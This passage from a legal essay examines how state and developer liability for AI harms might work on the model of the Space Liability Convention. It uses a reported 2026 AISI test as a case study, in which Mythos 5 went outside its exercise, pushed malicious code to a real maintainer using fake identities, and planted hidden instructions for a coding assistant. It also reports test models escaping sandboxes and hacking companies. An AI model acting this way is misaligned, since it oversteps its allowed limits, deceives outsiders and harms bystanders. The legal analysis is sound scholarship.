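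| Time limit | Six years from when the victim discovered the injury or should have | Usually one year from the damage |
| If the developer goes bankrupt | Victims may get little | The host state still owes the full amount |

Canada claimed about C$6 million for Cosmos 954, which caused no deaths or injuries, so an AI accident of that size would fall far below the thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's bill. For a large disaster, the bill has a clear advantage over the Convention because victims would not depend on their own government to claim for them, when it might prefer to stay on good terms with the United States. But the bill does not include compulsory insurance or public money, so victims of the largest disasters could win in court and collect only a fraction of their losses.

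The bill would also do little about a developer with no property in the United States. Weil recognises that judgments against foreign developers are hard to enforce, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's liability judgments. Such treaties would also give foreign victims another way to get compensation. For example, if Kenya passed its own strict liability law and its courts ruled against an American company, American courts would collect the money.

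Such a treaty requires much less of a host state than the Convention does, because it costs the government nothing. But it would help only people in countries with working courts and suitable laws. The vaccine funds that Tran cites, by contrast, offered compensation in conflict zones and in countries with weak legal systems. Tran also points out that the company closest to the harm may be a small local business that built its product on someone else's model and may be unable to pay much.

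Strict liability for developers seems better at making companies careful, since the people who decide whether to release a model would bear the cost, while state liability seems better at ensuring that foreign victims get paid. The nuclear treaties already combine the two by backing the operator's insurance with public money.

### Whether host states would agree

No state has to accept this kind of liability. The United States and the Soviet Union probably expected the Convention to cost them little, and the United States also wanted compensation if Soviet debris hit its citizens.

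The space powers expected small bills for debris, and governments would find it hard to expect the same for AI. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government that believed them would not offer an unlimited guarantee. A government that thought they were exaggerating might be more willing, but it would still lack the long record of harmless accidents that the space powers relied on.

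Reciprocity is also weaker for most pairs of countries. Kenya would gain protection against harm from American models, but the United States would gain almost nothing from Kenya's promise to pay, because Kenya has no frontier developer. Tran describes a similar dispute under the nuclear treaties, over whether countries with few or no reactors should share the cost of accidents at larger and riskier plants elsewhere. The United States and China are the exception, because each could suffer serious harm from the other's models and so would have something to gain from an agreement with the other.

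In late 2026 neither the US nor China appeared to be discussing an agreement to make states pay for AI harm. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November. "The AI arms race has a new front" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that according to China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

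The two countries had gone a little further in September 2026, when the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions"). Such a channel could help a state give the warning that Chesterman thinks it already owes, but it would not oblige anyone to pay.

Other governments have asked for more action on AI safety, but not for compensation. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth"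 (The Next Web, November 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (Al Jazeera, November 2026).

None of these initiatives, as reported, includes compensation. Guterres's framework is the most likely place to add it, because the framework's content has not been agreed yet and countries without frontier developers would have a majority in any UN negotiation. A similar majority probably helped shape the Convention. However, both space powers had accepted the principle of paying before detailed talks began, and no host state has accepted it for AI.

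Chesterman argues that stricter international laws attract fewer states, which is a general reason for pessimism. The Convention is a partial exception, but it has cost its parties very little. Chesterman's other example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests that a bargain might need to give states something in return. States gave up the pursuit of nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without frontier developers would likewise have to offer something that host states want, such as access to their markets or sites for data centres. They would have to do it together, because developers could otherwise sell to the countries that asked for less.

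Governments may object less to paying than to accepting blame. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's automated combat system had labelled the plane a fighter jet. The United States offered the families compensation soon afterwards, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million without admitting fault. Crootof concludes that states might welcome a category of liability that does not imply a crime, and Walton makes a similar point about cyberattacks. Their argument supports the Convention's approach, under which a state can owe money for something it was entitled to do.

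Liability for governments' own AI systems probably has the best chance of being adopted. Chesterman, Crootof and Walton all treat a state as answerable for its own use of AI, and a state can choose whether to use a system at all. The claims would be fewer and easier to foresee than claims over the public's use of commercial models. Military secrecy would still make them hard to prove, and neither the United States nor China has offered to pay even these claims.

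## A 2026 AI incident judged by the Convention's rules

In July 2026 an AI model that a British government body was testing attacked a real software project unconnected with the test. The attack failed, and no state has made a claim over it. But the facts are well documented and nobody disputes who ran the model, so the incident is a good case for trying out a treaty copied from the Convention.

### The July 2026 test

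The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests what frontier models can do. In late July it was running a security exercise in which seven models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, models went beyond the exercise in ten of those runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

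In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* credits a student in Texas with spotting the danger and warning the maintainer.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions mistakenly described the intended solution as off limits. AISI doesn't think the error fully explains what happened, because the model also went outside the exercise in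 some runs where it had the correct instructions.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in August, and AISI (2026) stated in October that the incident had caused none.

### Which states would be liable

If the AI treaty copied from the Convention identifies liable states by the developer's seat and the place of training, it also needs a counterpart to the first words of the Convention's definition of a launching state, which cover a state that itself "launches" an object. The natural equivalent is a state that itself runs the model.

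The United States would be liable because Anthropic is an American company, even if no American official knew about the test. Britain would be liable because AISI ran the model. If Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 in a third country, that country would be liable too, but for simplicity we assume it did all the training in the United States.

Without the test for running a model, Britain would owe nothing, even though its own officials connected the model to the internet with the filters off. The tests for the company's seat and the place of training work well enough for models that companies sell to the public, but they don't cover a government that runs a foreign company's model under conditions it chose.

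A victim could claim full compensation from either government, and both governments would then have grounds to dispute their shares. The evidence against Britain comes largely from AISI, which had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Four days before the first of the 19 actions, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It therefore knew that models broke the rules of its tests, though deceiving strangers goes much further than cheating.

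Other evidence points to Anthropic's training. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation and added information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. But six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where the models themselves, if asked, said that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic could therefore argue that its model was no worse, or not much worse, than the industry norm. That defence would be reasonable under a fault rule but irrelevant under absolute liability.

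### Why the maintainer has no claim

The maintainer is a bystander who neither agreed to the test nor stood to gain from it. Mythos 5 complicated this by also hiding instructions for an AI coding assistant, on the assumption that the maintainer used it. If the assistant had followed them, a liable state could have argued that people who use such tools accept the risk of the tools being tricked. The argument is weak, because the attack would still have come from a model that the maintainer had not chosen to use.

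The maintainer's government would therefore not have to prove that AISI or Anthropic was careless. But if the maintainer is British or American, the claim would probably fail, because the Convention excludes damage to a liable state's own nationals.

For a maintainer of any other nationality, the claim fails because there is no damage. Nobody was hurt, and the project was unharmed because the maintainer rejected the code. According to AISI, a member of the public opened the code, but in an isolated environment built for handling such code.

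The maintainer spent time dealing with the submission, the student spent time investigating it, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the model had left behind. On Haanappel's reading of the Convention, none of this counts as damage. Schwartz and Berlin would allow the reasonable cost of responding to a real danger, but Canada claimed only extra spending that it could document, and a few evenings of unpaid work involve no such spending. GitHub might be able to document its costs, but it is an American company, so the exclusion of nationals would apply to it.

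### The same event under present law

AISI belongs to a ministry, so international law treats its conduct as Britain's, even if nobody there had authorised an attack. It is less clear that everything a model does counts as the conduct of the body running it. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) proposes treating fully autonomous weapons much like organs of the state that fields them, which would attribute the weapons' actions to that state. So bold a rule may not be needed for AISI, because its staff chose to run the model with an open internet connection, and that choice is clearly the conduct of a state organ.

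The maintainer's government would still have to identify an obligation that Britain had breached. The most natural candidate is the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, but governments disagree about how it applies to computers. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to systems on another state's territory is unlawful, whatever its effects. Even on that view the claim is doubtful, because the maintainer rejected the code and so the malicious submission gave the model no access to the maintainer's systems.

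Britain's position is much narrower. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that international law contained a specific rule on sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervening in other states' affairs. A failed attempt to alter one person's software project is hardly such an intervention, so Britain probably broke no rule. If it did, the maintainer's government could ask for an acknowledgement or an apology without showing any loss, a remedy the copied treaty would not offer.

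The United States is in an even stronger position. Anthropic is a private company, and letting it share a model with an ally's testing body doesn't look like a failure of due diligence.

### Three variants with invented losses

The people, companies and sums in these variants are invented. In each variant, a company in Uruguay loses $40 million, and Uruguay claims compensation under the treaty copied from the Convention.

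| What changes | Liable states | Standard | Recoverable sum | Likely obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The code destroys equipment | United States and Britain | Absolute liability | $40 million | Proving that the code caused the failure |
| The loss is purely financial | United States and Britain, if there is any damage | Absolute liability | Little or nothing | The definition of damage |
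| Criminals destroy the equipment with a modified, downloaded model | China, and Canada if the treaty covers modifiers | Absolute liability | $40 million | Identifying the model |

### Destroyed equipment

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and a routine update had delivered it to a cold-storage company in Uruguay. The code disables the cooling machinery, which burns out and costs $40 million to replace.

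The deciding rule is absolute liability, the counterpart of Article II. The company is a bystander because it had chosen ordinary software and had no part in the test. Uruguay would have to show that the code caused the damage and that the United States or Britain was a liable state. It could then recover the full $40 million from either.

Both governments would probably blame the maintainer for accepting the code and the company for installing it without checking it. The Convention's only defence would not help the governments, because installing a routine update is not gross negligence. The maintainer's mistake would matter only if Uruguay were also claiming on the maintainer's behalf.

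Causation would be harder to prove. Britain has publicly confirmed that AISI ran the model, much as a Soviet representative confirmed where Cosmos 954 came from, but that doesn't prove why a machine failed in Uruguay. The records of the test would help. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a small number of researchers at each could analyse the unredacted transcripts for their investigation. AISI is also sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Uruguay would want similar access, but the Convention wouldn't entitle it to that.

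If Uruguay collected the full amount from the United States, the United States could ask Britain for a contribution. The Convention sets no shares for a joint launch, so the two governments would have to negotiate the split. If they agreed that Britain was three-quarters to blame, Britain would repay $30 million and the United States would bear $10 million, unless it could recover that from Anthropic.

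Under present law, Britain might well owe the same $40 million. Many states would regard physical damage on their territory as a breach of sovereignty, and AISI's account of its own mistakes would help Uruguay argue that Britain had not taken reasonable care. The United States would owe nothing unless it had failed to exercise due diligence. For a model run by a state body, the treaty would mainly let Uruguay claim from a second government and remove the need to prove a breach.

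The treaty would make a much bigger difference if a company had run the test. This case is realistic. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that an OpenAI system escaped its testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models hacked into three other organisations during testing. Present law does not attribute a private company's tests to the United States, but under the copied treaty the United States would have to pay for any physical damage those tests did to foreign bystanders.

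Victims can also try suing the developer. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The legal experts Tucker consulted thought lawsuits were possible but criminal cases would be very hard to prove, because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to break into other networks.

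### Financial loss

Suppose the same update reaches a currency dealer in Uruguay. The code makes the dealer's software quote wrong prices for a day, and the dealer loses $40 million to customers who buy too cheaply. Nobody is hurt, and the computers keep running.

The definition of damage decides this case because the Convention's list does not include trading losses. Uruguay has one good argument for recovering those losses. A computer that quotes wrong prices is less fit for a currency dealer's purposes, so it counts as damaged property under Schwartz and Berlin's test. If cleaning the computers cost $100,000, Uruguay could claim that amount for repairs. It could then argue that full restoration under Article XII includes the trading losses, just as the owner of a wrecked shop can claim for lost trade.

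A commission that accepted the whole argument would award $40.1 million, while one that accepted only the first step would award $100,000. A commission would probably accept the first step at most, because most losses from cyberattacks involve a computer that somebody has tampered with, and the full argument would therefore cover nearly every financial loss that the definition leaves out. The argument might still succeed, so states that wanted to exclude such losses would be wise to write the exclusion into the treaty. The dealer's business partners could not use the argument if their own computers were unaffected.

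Current law could give Uruguay more than the treaty would. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that commits a breach must compensate for any loss that can be valued in money, including proven lost profits. If Uruguay showed that Britain had breached an obligation, it could claim the $40 million without having to classify the loss as property damage. The French and African view of sovereignty would support Uruguay's claim, because the code entered the dealer's system, but Britain would deny that such a rule exists. An AI treaty should therefore state that victims can still rely on the general rules. Otherwise, it could leave people in the dealer's position worse off.

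### A downloaded model

In the last variant, a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. Someone in Canada removes the safeguards and republishes the modified weights, and criminals in Australia use them to destroy the cooling machinery in Uruguay. The physical damage is again $40 million, but AISI and Anthropic are not involved.

Open models are capable enough to make this plausible. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

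The result depends on how the treaty defines a liable state. China is liable because the developer has its seat and trained the model there. Canada is liable only if the treaty also holds liable the state where someone modified the model. Australia is not liable under the treaty, even though the criminals are there, because none of these tests depends on where a private user is. Britain and the United States are not liable either.

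China could object that two groups unconnected to its company had intervened before the damage occurred. The Convention has no exception for sabotage, so their involvement would help China only if it broke the chain of causation. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that when attackers exploit well-known weaknesses in an AI system, a state can't easily call their intervention unforeseeable. He is writing about states that deploy such systems themselves, whereas China has only hosted the developer. Still, people routinely remove safeguards from published models, so a government that allowed publication would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. China would have a better defence if the treaty covered only harm that the criminals could not have caused without the model.

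Uruguay would struggle most to prove which model the criminals used. AISI had a record of what Mythos 5 did at each step, but criminals who run a model on their own machines can delete such records. If Uruguay could identify the original model but not the person who modified it, China would bear the whole loss. If Uruguay could identify neither, it would have no state to claim from.

Under present law, Uruguay would probably recover nothing from any government, even with perfect evidence. The developer, the modifier and the criminals are all private, so each state would be liable only for its own lack of due diligence. Australia would be the most exposed to a claim, but only if its police had been able to stop the attack and had ignored a warning. Otherwise, the cold-storage company would have to seek compensation from the criminals or the people who supplied the model.
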